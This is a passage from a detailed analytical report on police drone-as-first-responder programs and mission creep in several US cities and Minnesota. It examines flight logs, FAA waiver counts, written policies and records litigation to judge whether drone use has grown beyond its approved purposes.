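In June 2024 the magazine WIRED published the best-known study of the Chula Vista log, based on more than 22 million flight coordinates. According to EFF's summary, about one flight in ten had no stated purpose, and for nearly 500 flights the reason was "unknown problem". The average flight exposed nearly 5,000 residents to the drone's camera. According to DroneXL's account, drones flew more often over the city's poorer, largely immigrant west side than over its wealthier east.

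The findings do not quite establish the "classic case of self-perpetuating mission creep" that experts saw, according to WIRED, because uneven exposure might simply reflect where people call the police. The department says the western part of the city accounts for about 30% of its area and 70% of its priority calls. A fairer test would compare drone flights per call on the two sides of the city. Either way, people on the west side have more drones overhead, most of them flying to emergencies that don't involve the people below.

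The police have a good explanation for the "unknown problem" flights. Sergeant Anthony Molina said in Government Technology's *Drone Cops* that the label can mean a caller who screams and says nothing, and that officers have to go at once. The department reasonably began to change the wording because the public took it to mean something trivial, so a drop in "unknown problem" flights after 2024 would partly reflect the new wording.

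There is no comparable answer for the flights with no recorded reason. CBS 8, a San Diego television station, requested records of all 8,883 flights from January 2022 to February 13, 2024. The police had marked 11% of them "protected call type" and would not explain the term, citing a lawsuit. The label can't simply be for sensitive crimes, because the same records listed homicides, prostitution and weapons at schools. These may be largely the same flights that WIRED found had no listed purpose, but nobody has confirmed this.

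### The fight over the video

The lawsuit the police cited was about whether outsiders could check the log against the footage. On April 5, 2021, Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, requested all drone video from March 2021 except footage tied to pending investigations. KPBS (2023) reported that he wanted to verify the police's assurances that they did not use drones to spy on residents.

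The city refused, arguing that all drone video was an investigative record and therefore exempt under California's public records law. It also argued that redaction would be too burdensome, because the 537 videos ran for nearly 92 hours and blurring faces and backyards, at 20 hours of work per hour of footage, would take one employee 229 workdays. Castañares sued and lost at trial in April 2023.

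In December 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling and told the city to sort the footage into three groups. Video in an investigative file is exempt, and so is video of police checking whether someone had broken the law, even if they never opened a file. Video of a simple factual inquiry is not automatically exempt. The judges' examples were a mountain lion in a neighborhood, a water leak and a stranded motorist.

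The city had argued that every response to a 911 call is an investigation, since any call might turn out to involve a crime. Under that reading, "investigation" would cover anything a caller mentions, and checking whether a flight was part of one would be pointless. The court rejected the blanket rule, but it was also unpersuaded by Castañares's claim that "much" of the footage had nothing to do with investigations, noting that he had offered four examples out of about 370 responses. The judges also noted that some after-action reports listed "arson" as the reason and others "fire", with no explanation of the difference.

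What happened next is the only independent check of the department's labels against its video. La Prensa San Diego's *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case* gives the figures, as the winning side's own newspaper. The city put 298 videos in the first group, 57 in the second and 7 in the third. Castañares disputed 30 of the 57, and a judge watched those and the 7. He ordered the city to release 25: all of the third group and 18 that the city had called investigations. (The city says "approximately 24".)

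The judge concluded that the police had mislabeled 18 of the 30 disputed flights. Castañares picked those 30, so the error rate among the other flights was probably much lower. The two released videos that his newspaper describes are harmless. In one, a drone looked for a burning car and found nothing. In the other, it looked for a Jeep that had reportedly gone off a freeway. Both flights began with an emergency call, as the police had always said. The other 337 videos remain closed to the public, so misuse can't be ruled out, but the case doesn't support the idea that the police were spying on residents.

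The redaction burden also shrank, from 229 workdays to around 16 if the 25 videos were of average length. California's supreme court refused to hear the city's final appeal in August 2025. In October a judge ordered the city to pay Castañares's lawyer $499,114, DroneXL (2025) reported.

### Testing the log

Anybody can test a flight log for mission creep by matching flights to calls, comparing the mix of reasons over time, and checking each reason against the authorized list. For example, *Chula Vista Police, CA*, a copy of the department's log from the data firm AH Datalytics, covers 24,348 flights from April 1, 2021 to September 2, 2026. Of these, 91.4% have a case number and about 2,100 do not.

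The latest 50 flights ran from the afternoon of August 28 to the afternoon of September 2, 2026. Thirty-nine of them list a reason and an incident number. Three of the numbers appear twice, so these 39 flights cover 36 incidents. The other 11 flights list neither.

All 11 blank entries give one of two exact street addresses, while most other entries give only a block or an intersection. Four give 315 Fourth Avenue, the police headquarters, and seven give 330 Moss Street, which appears to be the hospital campus where the department opened its second launch site in 2019. The software probably filled in the launch address when nobody typed a different one.

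Five of the seven Moss Street flights left within ten minutes of a flight with a stated reason, and one left in the same minute as a drone sent to a vehicle pursuit. If the 11 flights with no stated reason had been scattered at random over the hours when drones were flying, only about two would have been that close to another flight. So some may have been second drones sent to the same incident. The rest may well have been tests or training.

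If that guess is right, much of the suspicious tenth of the log reflects careless record keeping. The department could settle the matter by entering "test flight" in the empty column. Until it does, a blank entry for a test flight looks the same as one for a drone that went somewhere it shouldn't have.

The dispatch records are still needed to confirm that the 36 numbered incidents began with a call. At least one probably did not. On August 30 a drone flew to Nacion Avenue for "LPR", the usual abbreviation for license plate reader. Most likely a fixed camera had spotted a wanted car and the police sent a drone to find it. The policy would allow this as a legitimate investigation, but it would not fit the city's statement that drones fly only in response to calls.

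If disturbances made up a growing share of flights, the police might have drifted from emergencies toward nuisances. Government Technology found that nearly 12% of drone responses over the first six years were for a disturbance involving a person. CBS 8 found that 17% were for general disturbances from 2022 through early 2024. Disturbances account for 4 of the 50 recent flights, or 8%.

Those figures can't show a trend. Fifty flights are far too few. If the true share were 12%, the standard error would be

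√(0.12 × 0.88 / 50) ≈ 4.6 percentage points,

so a sample of 50 could easily show anything from 3% to 21%. With a full year of 4,000 flights the standard error would fall to about half a point, which is precise enough to detect a real change.

The flight labels are a worse problem. EFF used the city's dashboard and reported that more than 20% of flights were for welfare checks or mental health crises. Government Technology used the city's public data at about the same time and found 6% for mental health evaluations and 3% for welfare checks. The two presumably grouped the calls differently. Labels can also change within one incident. On August 31, two flights to Eastlake Parkway had the same incident number, but the first was labeled "Traffic Hazard" and the second, three and a half hours later, was labeled "Subject causing a disturbance".

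Data on outcomes have the same problem. In CBS 8's data, only 21 of 8,883 flights ended in an arrest or citation. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) says drones had "played a role in" 4,138 arrests by May 2026, about one for every six missions. At that rate, CBS 8 should have found nearly 1,500 arrests. The records CBS 8 obtained probably list most such flights as assisting officers. The two figures may both be accurate, but they give very different impressions of the program.

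The result of checking reasons against the list depends on which of the three descriptions one uses. The grouping below is a judgment based only on the labels.

| Reason logged | Flights | In response to a call? | High priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, weapons, robbery, burglary, vehicle pursuit, restraining order violation | 10 | Mostly | Yes |
| Fire, collision, missing person, mental health | 6 | Yes | Mostly |
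| Disturbance, suspicious person, vehicle or circumstances, "check the area" | 11 | Probably | The label doesn't settle it |
| Vandalism, theft, indecent exposure, drunkenness, thrown objects, traffic hazard or dispute | 9 | Probably | Doubtful |
| Narcotics, stolen vehicle, LPR | 3 | Possibly not | The label doesn't settle it |
| None given | 11 | Unknown | Unknown |

All 39 flights with a recorded reason are compatible with the written policy, which rules out only general surveillance and patrol. A few may not fit "only in response to calls", and nine look doubtful as "high-priority" responses. The police could fairly reply that a call logged as "Vandalism" might have involved a man smashing windows with people inside. In Oceanside, another city in San Diego County, officials say their drones typically respond only to calls about crimes. If Oceanside wrote that into its policy, a flight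 to a water leak would be easy to identify as an exception.

Matching a flight to a dispatch call does not prove that the flight stayed within its purpose. A drone sent to a burglary could stay and watch the house next door. Chula Vista's log maps each flight's path, but the published data do not include flight times, so lingering is hard to detect. The police require the camera to point at the horizon on the way back, but outsiders cannot check whether pilots comply without the video.

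In February 2025 the FAA let the department fly in airspace that had been off limits, and the police began DFR operations at the city's concert amphitheater. The police announced this as a further "layer of safety" for large events and said that the drones do not patrol or carry out general surveillance. Both can be true if a drone goes to the venue only when somebody calls. A drone that hovered over the crowd all evening would be monitoring the event, which is not what the police described in 2018. Anyone could check by listing the flights to the amphitheater on concert nights and seeing which had an incident number before takeoff.

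The number of drone flights is weak evidence of their purpose. Chula Vista police used drones on about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, or 5% of all their calls that year, but this shows only that the volume grew. The same caution applies to New York's flight totals. Chula Vista's pace later slowed. The department passed 10,000 missions in March 2022, 20,000 in July 2024 and 25,000 in May 2026, so its average fell from about 360 missions a month to about 230. Molina had said in 2024 that the police were trimming the calls they responded to because of privacy concerns. The slower pace is consistent with that, and the police deserve credit for it.

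Flight logs do not record what happens to the video afterward. Chula Vista police unwittingly gave immigration agencies data from their license plate readers for three years from 2017, inewsource reported, and even a perfect flight log would not have revealed a similar leak of drone footage. This gap may soon matter more. *Flock and Chula Vista may expand their business relationship* (Ganjoo, 2026) reports that city staff proposed in August 2026 to move the drone program to Flock Safety, which also sells plate readers, to save $1.2 million a year.

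### New Orleans and San Diego

Most departments publish totals once a year. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones) Annual Report* for 2025, which is unusually detailed in some respects, lists 916 flights by ten pilots. The flights averaged 19 minutes, and 300 of them took off from a single address in the French Quarter. Department policy allows drones only for "specific public safety missions".

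The report is nearly useless for checking that. After a flight, pilots can select one or more types of incident, and the report lists the five most common answers: 53 flights for training or other non-operational purposes, 32 for calls for service, 19 for calls combined with watching an event, 9 for events alone and 2 for barricades. These cover 115 of the 916 flights. Since the fifth most common answer had only two flights, no other answer can have had more, and the remaining 801 flights would need at least 401 different answers. The only sensible explanation is that pilots left the field blank most of the time.

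The New Orleans log therefore has a much bigger gap than the one WIRED found in Chula Vista, and the other details don't fill it. The busiest pilots worked in narcotics, homicide and special operations, but an officer's unit does not show why the officer was flying. Events could plausibly explain many of the French Quarter flights, and police did use drones at special events, according to the report. The 801 could also include unapproved uses, which the department's own reviewers would have trouble finding.

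The San Diego police count drone "operations" instead of flights and leave out training. They recorded 110 operations between July 2024 and June 2025, mostly SWAT support, high-risk tactical work and searches for suspects, plus events such as Comic-Con and the Pride parade. The following year they recorded 135, a 23% rise, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Unit Annual Report FY2026* (2026). Operations outside the city, which might involve lending drones to other agencies, fell from 15 to 9. San Diego's 135 operations, New Orleans's 916 flights and Chula Vista's 25,000 missions are different units, so they can't be used to rank the cities.

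### Counting waivers

The number of FAA waivers is the closest thing to a national count of DFR programs. In April 2025, the FAA introduced a faster process in which agencies apply by email using standard checklists. By all accounts, approvals then rose sharply, but the published numbers seem to conflict. EFF and DroneXL (2026) have each tracked the count, and the news site Police1 gives a very different figure for the earlier years.

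| Period or date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | Just over 50 DFR waivers | Police1 |
| 2018 to April 2025 | 976 waivers for DFR-style flights | FAA, quoted by EFF |
| First two months of the new process | 410 waivers | FAA, quoted by EFF |
| September 2025 | More than 400 | DroneXL |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | More than 1,000 agencies | FAA records released to EFF |
| March 2026 | More than 1,100 | DroneXL |
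| Late November 2026 | 1,600 entries | FAA's running list |

The widest gap, between 50 and 976, probably comes from different definitions. Before 2025 the FAA also issued simpler waivers for tactical and first-responder flights beyond the pilot's sight. The 976 seems to include them, while the 50 seems to cover only full DFR programs. DroneXL's September figure looks like the FAA's earlier 410, which was out of date by then. The other figures are consistent if the count under the new process started from zero in April 2025.

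On that reading, agencies received about 100 waivers a month in the first ten months and somewhat more than 60 a month since then. The comparison is rough because the FAA's list counts waivers, and one agency could hold more than one.

The list also goes well beyond police drones. Among 25 consecutive entries, four belong to fire services alone, and others belong to a state university and the Federal Air Marshal Service. The same 25 include the San Diego police, who in mid-2026 were considering a DFR program but did not have one.

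The number of waiver holders that actually fly is unknown. Axon, a police equipment company that sells drone as first responder (DFR) systems, estimated in early 2026 that a DFR mission launches somewhere in the United States about every 30 seconds, or about 2,880 times a day. Chula Vista's log shows 346 flights in a recent month, or 11 to 12 a day, so about 250 programs of that size would produce Axon's figure. If the estimate is roughly right, there may be a few hundred busy programs, or a larger number that fly only occasionally.

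None of these counts directly measures mission creep, because waiver holders do not have to report routine flights to the FAA. The first of the new waivers expire in the spring of 2029. By then, a city will be able to see how its police department's use of drones has changed if it has required the department to log the reasons and call numbers for flights. Otherwise, it will have to rely on the department's own account.

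## Written policies compared with practice in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles

A flight log reveals mission creep only when it can be compared with a list of approved purposes. Big-city police departments have usually rewritten that list several times, and comparing the versions shows when they received, or gave themselves, permission for something new. Finding out whether officers were already doing it, and how often, takes flight counts, an audit or news reporting. New York and San Francisco have enough records of both policy and practice to compare the two. Los Angeles and Philadelphia are more useful for showing how much depends on who decides what is allowed.

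### How surveillance ordinances work

A surveillance ordinance requires police to describe a technology publicly before they use it. The department writes a policy on purposes, storage and access, and residents comment on it. Under stronger ordinances, elected officials then vote. The department reports on its use every year and must repeat the process before using the technology for a new purpose, a requirement meant to stop mission creep.

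New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 is one of the weaker surveillance oversight laws. Police must publish a draft policy 90 days before using a new technology. Residents have 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments and publish a final policy. Police must write an addendum to the policy when they upgrade a technology or use it for a new purpose. The City Council has no vote on these policies, so the police department makes the final decision.

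California's AB 481, a 2021 state law, is stronger. It classes drones as military equipment and requires approval by ordinance before police use them "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved", which is very close to a ban on unapproved expansion. Elected officials also review the approval each year. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) reports that routine hearings on police drones have become heated, partly because of this law.

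Research on whether such laws restrain police is thin. In a study of Seattle's ordinance, *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) found that city staff sometimes did not recognize that the technologies they were describing relied on algorithms. The closest thing to a continuing study is the annual audit of the New York police that the POST Act requires the city's Department of Investigation to conduct. The department's Inspector General for the police reported in November 2022 that the police had mostly published the required policies, but that many used similar generic wording, which made compliance hard to check. A second report, in May 2024, covered five newer technologies, including a robot dog, and a third, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2024),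 covered drones.

### New York's catch-all clause

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) announced its drone program on December 4, 2018, with 14 drones flown by one specialist unit, the Technical Assistance Response Unit. On April 11, 2021, it published its first drone policy under the POST Act, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (NYPD, 2021). The policy lists seven fairly specific purposes: search and rescue, documenting crashes and crime scenes, searching large scenes for evidence, hazardous materials incidents, monitoring traffic and crowds at large events, hostage and barricade situations, and aerial observation at shootings or large events. It prohibits using drones for traffic enforcement or "routine foot patrol by officers".

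The policy also allows "other situations with the approval of the Chief of Department", the highest-ranking uniformed officer. At first this clause hardly mattered. The counts below are the Inspector General's figures for drone deployments, regrouped.

| Reason for deployment | 2022 | 2023 | January to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 102 | 111 | 125 |
| Specific categories, such as search and rescue | 29 | 66 | 214 |
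| Public safety, emergency or other situation approved by the Chief of Department | 5 | 387 | 817 |
| DFR | 0 | 0 | 1,715 |
| Total | 136 | 564 | 2,871 |

(The Inspector General's own total for 2023 is 540, which seems to leave out 24 training and testing flights.)

New York's drone program grew mainly through the catch-all clause, which has no stated limit. Deployments under the catch-all and drone as first responder (DFR) together rose from 5 to 2,532, or 92% of 2024 flights that weren't for training or testing. Deployments in the specific categories rose about sevenfold, which reflects more flights for the same purposes.

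The change began on August 31, 2023, when Kaz Daughtry, then an assistant commissioner, announced that drones would answer both priority and non-priority calls over Labor Day weekend, including complaints about large private gatherings during J'Ouvert, a Caribbean street celebration in Brooklyn. Afterward Daughtry reported that a drone had reached the scene of a shooting within 25 seconds. The NYPD's addendum updating its approved drone uses is dated September 8, four days after Labor Day, and the department posted the new policy on September 22.

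So the police disclosed the wider uses in their policy after those uses had begun. If the Chief of Department approved the weekend's flights, though, the 2021 policy already allowed them. Few residents would have expected a drone over a barbecue after reading the policy's references to hostages and hazardous materials.

### Two percentages from one count

In November 2025 the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group known as S.T.O.P., published a report on the program. On the page summarizing it, S.T.O.P. put the growth in NYPD drone use from 2022 to 2024 at 3,102%. In its press release, S.T.O.P. (2025) put the growth over the same years at 3,200%. The base in 2022 was 136 flights, and a total of 4,355 flights in 2024 would explain both figures:

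(4,355 − 136) / 136 ≈ 31.02, an increase of 3,102%

4,355 / 136 ≈ 32.02, so use in 2024 was 3,202% of use in 2022

The press release probably reported the rounded ratio as if it were the increase. The total of 4,355 is inferred from the percentages, but it fits the city's statement in November 2024 that drones had flown more than 4,000 missions in the past year. DroneXL (2025) applied the 3,200% figure to the first half of 2025. That can't be right, because police flew drones 6,546 times in those six months, 48 times the total for all of 2022 and ten times the 647 flights of early 2024.

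The 2022 base is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Three-quarters of that year's flights were training or testing, leaving only 34 operational ones. New York flew 81 times as many operational flights, 2,746, in the first nine months of 2024, so S.T.O.P.'s headline figure, if anything, understates the change. But any growth rate from such a small base sounds alarming. At 4,355 flights, New York was flying about 12 times a day, roughly as often as Chula Vista, a far smaller city.

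### DFR, patrols and protests

Police officials told a congressional committee in May 2024 that they planned a DFR program, and the pilot began in July. In November Mayor Eric Adams announced that the program was operating in five commands, each with two rooftop drones. The drones respond to searches for missing people, alerts from the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system, and reports of robberies and grand larcenies.

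The policy in force at the time, from September 2023, had no section on DFR. Its catch-all provision gave the example of incidents with a risk of physical harm, which easily covers a shooting but fits a grand larceny (a serious theft) much less well. The NYPD's list of addenda and revisions has no entry between September 2023 and February 2026, so the program ran for about 19 months before the policy described it.

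DFR is still best classed as an approved expansion, because the department had the power to approve it and officials announced it openly. The delay is a failure of disclosure. If DFR was a new purpose or manner of use, as it seems to be, the POST Act required an addendum.

Patrols are harder to classify. Eleni Manis, S.T.O.P.'s research director, said that the program had become "exactly what the department promised it wouldn't", with routine patrols watching people "from protests to picnics". The Inspector General found planned patrols, mostly for safety. Drones searched for sharks and riptides along beaches, and for children riding on top of subway trains on school-day afternoons. When officers spotted a child, they had the train stopped and later showed the parents the video. Vital City's *How Not to Use NYPD Drones* quotes a broader ambition to patrol neighborhoods in search of "anomalies".

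The sensible reading of the ban on "routine foot patrol by officers" is that the drafters wanted to keep drones out of everyday patrol, which would make neighborhood drone patrols an unapproved expansion. A police lawyer could argue that the ban doesn't apply because drones don't patrol on foot. The published counts don't show how common these patrols are, because they have no "patrol" category.

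The legality of protest flights is less doubtful. The 2021 policy already listed crowd monitoring, so the drone flights over the "No Kings" protests in June and October 2025, to which S.T.O.P. objected, were authorized uses. Analyzing the footage afterward could be more intrusive. Gothamist's *The NYPD is using drones 3 times more* reported that police can run drone footage through facial recognition software at headquarters, and officials said that a detective reviews every match before an arrest. The 2021 policy said that the drones "cannot conduct facial recognition analysis," but it also disclosed that officers can take a still image and analyze that.

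### What the Inspector General found

The December 2024 report is the best evidence that practice in New York departed from the written policy. Only the specialist unit was supposed to fly drones, but several other units had their own, including the Transit Bureau and the Counterterrorism Division. Transit officers had been flying drones without the specialist unit's supervision since at least January 2024. The commander of the new Drone Team also reported to a deputy commissioner, although the policy called for reporting to the highest uniformed officer.

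The NYPD had also bought equipment that the policy didn't mention. Some drones could fly by themselves, map a scene in three dimensions, carry two-way audio or break a window to enter a building. The POST Act required the department to disclose these added capabilities. An expansion counts as approved only if it is public, so these were unapproved until the police published them, even though someone in the department must have authorized the purchases.

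The Inspector General couldn't determine whether the flights followed the policy. Her office asked for deployment records in May 2024. The police sent some on December 13, five days before the report came out, and those covered only the Transit Bureau. An annual audit is a strong safeguard on paper, but the police could weaken it by answering slowly.

### The 2026 policy

The current version, the NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), resolved several of the complaints by naming the drone models, the glass breaker and the mapping features, and by describing DFR. It also changed some rules considerably.

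| | April 2021 | February 2026 | Form of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Seven specific purposes and a catch-all | Adds DFR for robberies, grand larcenies and other crimes in progress | Approved, disclosed late |
| Who may fly | One specialist unit | Trained and certified officers in other units too | Unapproved until the policy changed |
| Technical capability | No video analytics | Object recognition to follow a person or vehicle in a pursuit | Approved |
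| Data kept | 30 days | 39 months | Approved |
| Agencies with access | Case-by-case access to police computer systems | Also temporary access to the video feed, on request | Approved |

People still quote the 30-day limit as New York's rule, but the new retention period is about 40 times as long. A resident would have had trouble noticing the change, because the new document's summary of changes repeats the 2021 summary word for word. According to the document, the revision brings the policy into line with a 2025 amendment to the POST Act. One change listed in the 2021 summary is the removal of a statement that the drones don't use artificial intelligence. The police dropped that statement because a commenter had pointed out that the term had no standard definition. They kept a narrower assurance about video analytics, but the new policy removes that too.

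Nothing here is mission creep in the strict sense, since the department may rewrite its own policy.

### San Francisco before and after Proposition E

San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors has a stronger role, at least in law. The city already had a surveillance ordinance, Chapter 19B of its administrative code, when its police sought drones. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) drafted a policy under the ordinance that limited drones to listed uses, including high-risk search warrants, hostage negotiations, armed or violent suspects, natural disasters and sideshows, where drivers perform stunts in the street.

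Voters superseded that draft on March 5, 2024, when 54% approved Proposition E. It let police use drones for vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations, limited how long they could keep footage, and exempted police drones from Chapter 19B. Until January 2027, the Board can change these provisions only with eight of its 11 votes. San Francisco Public Press reports that other city departments still need a Board-approved drone policy. When the Public Works department wanted drones to catch illegal dumping, it went to the Board, which gave final approval on June 9, 2026, according to San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026). This was an approved expansion, whereas Baltimore's police began using aerial surveillance against illegal dumping in 2016 without such approval.

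After Proposition E, the state law AB 481 still required the Board of Supervisors to approve a drone policy. Police began with six drones in two specialist units under the San Francisco Police Department's *Department Drone Policy Unit Order Issued to Technical Services Unit (TSU) (24-01)* (2024), dated May 16. The Board approved a policy on September 24 by nine votes to two, as recorded in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024). Between those dates, police flew drones over the Pride celebrations for more than five hours, the San Francisco Chronicle reported. Gazetteer SF reported flights at the Outside Lands music festival and at the Dolores hill bomb, a skateboarding event.

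The voters' authorization of drones gives the police a better defense than most departments could offer, but it doesn't do much to justify the Pride flight. A five-hour flight above a parade is hard to describe as an active criminal investigation or a pursuit, and the Board had not yet approved anything. Unless a particular threat explains it, the flight looks like an unapproved expansion.

### Patrol flights in 2025

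The clearest dispute is about drone patrols. In September 2026 the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, the ACLU of Northern California and other groups pointed out in a letter to the city's police commission, *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), that the policy the Board approved in 2024 covered pursuits, criminal investigations and other uses, but not patrol. The department then disclosed in its annual report that it had deployed drones about 1,122 times in 2025, up from roughly 350, and that patrols were among the reasons.

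If the letter describes the 2024 policy correctly, those patrols were mission creep in the strict sense, and the evidence comes from the department's own report. The extent is unclear because the 1,122 deployments also include training and simulations, and the letter gives no separate figure for patrols.

The Board accepted the annual report unanimously in the summer of 2026 and authorized continued use of drones as the report described it. The public defender's lawyers argue that state law requires an ordinance passed before a new use begins, whereas the Board passed only a resolution, after the use had begun. The objection is technical but has some force, because supervisors voting on an annual report are reviewing the past year and can easily miss a clause about patrols in a long document. Even if the resolution is valid, it can approve only patrols flown after it passed.

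The number of flights has grown too. San Francisco Bay View, which campaigns against the program, cites city data showing 1,391 police drone flights in January and February 2026, up 673% from the same months of 2025. That implies about 180 flights in early 2025, or 90 a month, consistent with that year's total of 1,122. Melendez and Myers (2026), in *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, counted more than 600 flights a month in the spring. If the reasons for flying stayed the same, only the volume has grown, but the city's records aren't enough to confirm that. Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, found vague and missing entries in the flight records.

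### The argument over the 2026 draft

The San Francisco Police Department published a new drone policy, *Department General Order 10.12* (2026), for public review in February 2026. A revised draft, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), followed on June 30. It let officers use drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", apart from a short list of prohibited uses such as harassment and personal errands. It also let pilots close a call without any officer going to the scene.

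Under that wording, hardly any flight could exceed what the policy allows. Proposition E normally requires community engagement before the commission takes up such a change, but it lets the police chief waive that requirement. Chief Derrick Lew did so in a letter of the same date (San Francisco Police Department, *DGO 10.12*, 2026).

Lipton and Hussain (2026) wrote in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that drone use had already "outpaced its documented policy" and that the draft could introduce general surveillance of the whole city. The public defender's letter objects to patrol flights because, without a reported crime to start from, the pilot watches first and looks for a reason afterward. Baltimore's auditors objected to supplemental requests for much the same reason. The letter adds that Chula Vista, Culver City and several other California departments ban patrol flights and still run drone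 programs.

The San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses* replies to nine recommendations from the city's police oversight agency. The department accepted none of them into the draft, though it agreed to put audit rules in a separate order. It mainly argued that a drone is "merely a tool" and that officers who fly one have to obey the same rules as officers who don't. It added that the courts allow police to look down from public airspace at what anyone could see. The department said it wanted to catch criminals and had no interest in monitoring protesters. It also said its storage system logs everyone who opens footage and that it would adapt if courts ruled against it.

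The point about equal rules is reasonable, and it explains why police don't see patrol as a new purpose. They reason that because officers may patrol, their drones may too. But AB 481 requires approval for each purpose of the equipment, whatever officers may do on foot. The department also said that the draft required monthly public flight logs, but the June 30 text mentions only annual reports. The monthly log comes from the 2024 order.

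A police spokesman said that crime was down a further 20% in 2026 and that drones had played a huge part (KTVU, *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program*, 2026). Crime might have fallen without them. The department says its research office is working with outside academics to evaluate the program.

A security lapse made the commissioners more cautious. WIRED reported in July 2026 that a sharing link had left live drone video open to anyone for about six months. At the commission's September meeting, a police captain said the department had closed the leak but didn't know who else had seen the footage, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026). The commission's president, a retired judge appointed by the mayor, sent the draft back for changes.

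On October 14 the commission passed an amended version by five votes to one. According to *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026), it bars "general surveillance" and requires a warrant for using a drone specifically to look inside a home or an enclosed yard. It allows drones for active criminal investigations, training and "public safety". That is an improvement on "any situation", though "public safety" could be stretched as far as New York's catch-all. The policy still needed the Board's approval, which would make the wider uses an approved expansion. Public pressure changed the text, while New York's comment period seems to have left the 39 months unchanged.

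### Los Angeles and the promise of no mission creep

In October 2017 the Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian board that the mayor appoints, approved a one-year trial of drones for the SWAT team. Protesters feared the police would find more uses for the drones, and officials assured them there would be no mission creep. The commission made the program permanent in 2019. In 2025 it widened the policy to cover ordinary calls for service and approved a drone as first responder (DFR) program.

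The promise made at the 2017 meeting didn't specify whether the tool's uses would never grow or would never grow without a vote. A resident who remembered the meeting could fairly say that the promise had failed, because a tool for armed standoffs now goes to everyday emergencies, while the police could fairly say they had kept it, because they asked the commission each time.

By the strict test these are approved expansions. However, the state law AB 481 gives the decision to elected officials, and police commissioners aren't elected, so the new uses also needed the City Council's approval before they began.

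Los Angeles publishes its drones' flight paths, so outsiders can at least see where the drones go. They would have to use those records, not the policy, to check whether police keep to the approved limits.

### Philadelphia, where the police decide alone

Philadelphia has no comparable ordinance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia police expand drone use, but with little oversight from above* found that the department had deployed its 21 drones nearly 8,000 times in about two years without limits from the City Council. The police had owned four drones for SWAT standoffs since 2018, and a deputy commissioner first told the public about them in September 2023. The drone-as-first-responder program began in the Kensington neighborhood in 2024 and spread to two more areas. Police have also used the drones to monitor traffic jams near the stadiums.

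Philadelphia's city council had no say in the police drone program, partly because it didn't have to fund it. The Philadelphia Police Foundation, a nonprofit, donated nine of the drones, and Councilmember Rue Landau said this allowed the program to start without independent oversight. Baltimore's surveillance planes avoided a council vote in much the same way, because a philanthropy paid for them. Boston, by contrast, requires an annual report on every police surveillance technology, and Illinois requires every police department that owns drones to report on them annually.

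The department has a written directive. It bans routine patrol, facial recognition by drone and the use of drones to deter protest. Two versions were online, one full of redactions and crossed-out text. David Rudovsky, a civil rights lawyer whom the police had asked to advise on the policy, agreed to help but said he then heard nothing more. When the Inquirer showed him the directive, he noticed that it doesn't specify when officers need a warrant, for example to follow a particular person.

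Police Commissioner Kevin Bethel denies that this is surveillance, saying, "We don't have drones sitting there all day." The department also says it held more than 20 community meetings and is building a public dashboard of flights. None of the reported flights clearly breaks the directive.

The growth from standoffs to 911 calls is an approved expansion, since the department had the authority to decide and eventually did so in public. That label does not fit the years of SWAT flights that nobody outside the department knew about very well. The rest is volume growth, or at least nobody can show otherwise. In one recent month the drones flew almost 32 times a day, nearly three times Chula Vista's rate, and the public had no log of the reasons for the flights to check whether they complied with the ban on patrol.

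## Statutes that list permitted uses: Minnesota, Illinois and France

Philadelphia's police could widen their own directive whenever they chose, but in Minnesota, Illinois and France a statute lists the purposes for which police may fly drones, and only legislators can add to it. Legislators in all three places have voted for more drone uses since 2020, so the lists have not stopped the expansion, though much of it has gone through the legislature. Police in Minnesota have also stretched their list a long way without any amendment.

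### Minnesota's warrant rule

Minnesota's drone law dates from May 2020. The current text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (section 626.19), prohibits police from using a drone without a search warrant unless a listed exception applies. The original version had nine exceptions. The broadest allows police to collect information from a public area on "reasonable suspicion of criminal activity", even if the crime is minor. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than the probable cause required for a warrant.

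The list came out of bargaining. An article from the Minnesota House of Representatives reports that the ACLU worked with the bill's sponsor, John Lesch, and with police agencies that feared the bill would interfere with routine flights. Lesch, who has since left the legislature, is still unhappy that police got an exception for public gatherings.

The law also sets limits that apply to every flight. Police need a warrant to use facial recognition with a drone. They must delete footage within seven days unless it is part of an active criminal investigation. For each flight, they must record a case number, the factual basis and the exception they are relying on. Courts may not admit evidence collected in violation of the law, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

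The limit on filming protests is weaker than it looks because any of the listed exceptions overrides it, including one for public events with a heightened safety risk.

### What the annual reports show

Each January, Minnesota police agencies must tell the state the date of and reason for every drone flight they made without a warrant, and what their drone program cost. The Bureau of Criminal Apprehension (BCA), a state police agency, publishes the figures in June. The table combines the BCA's *2020 Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) with its reports for 2021 through 2024. The 2025 total is from DroneXL (2026).

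| Stated reason | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or public relations | 506 | 1,042 | 1,328 | 1,986 | 2,722 | – |
| Emergency with a risk of death or injury | 352 | 512 | 699 | 1,031 | 1,725 | – |
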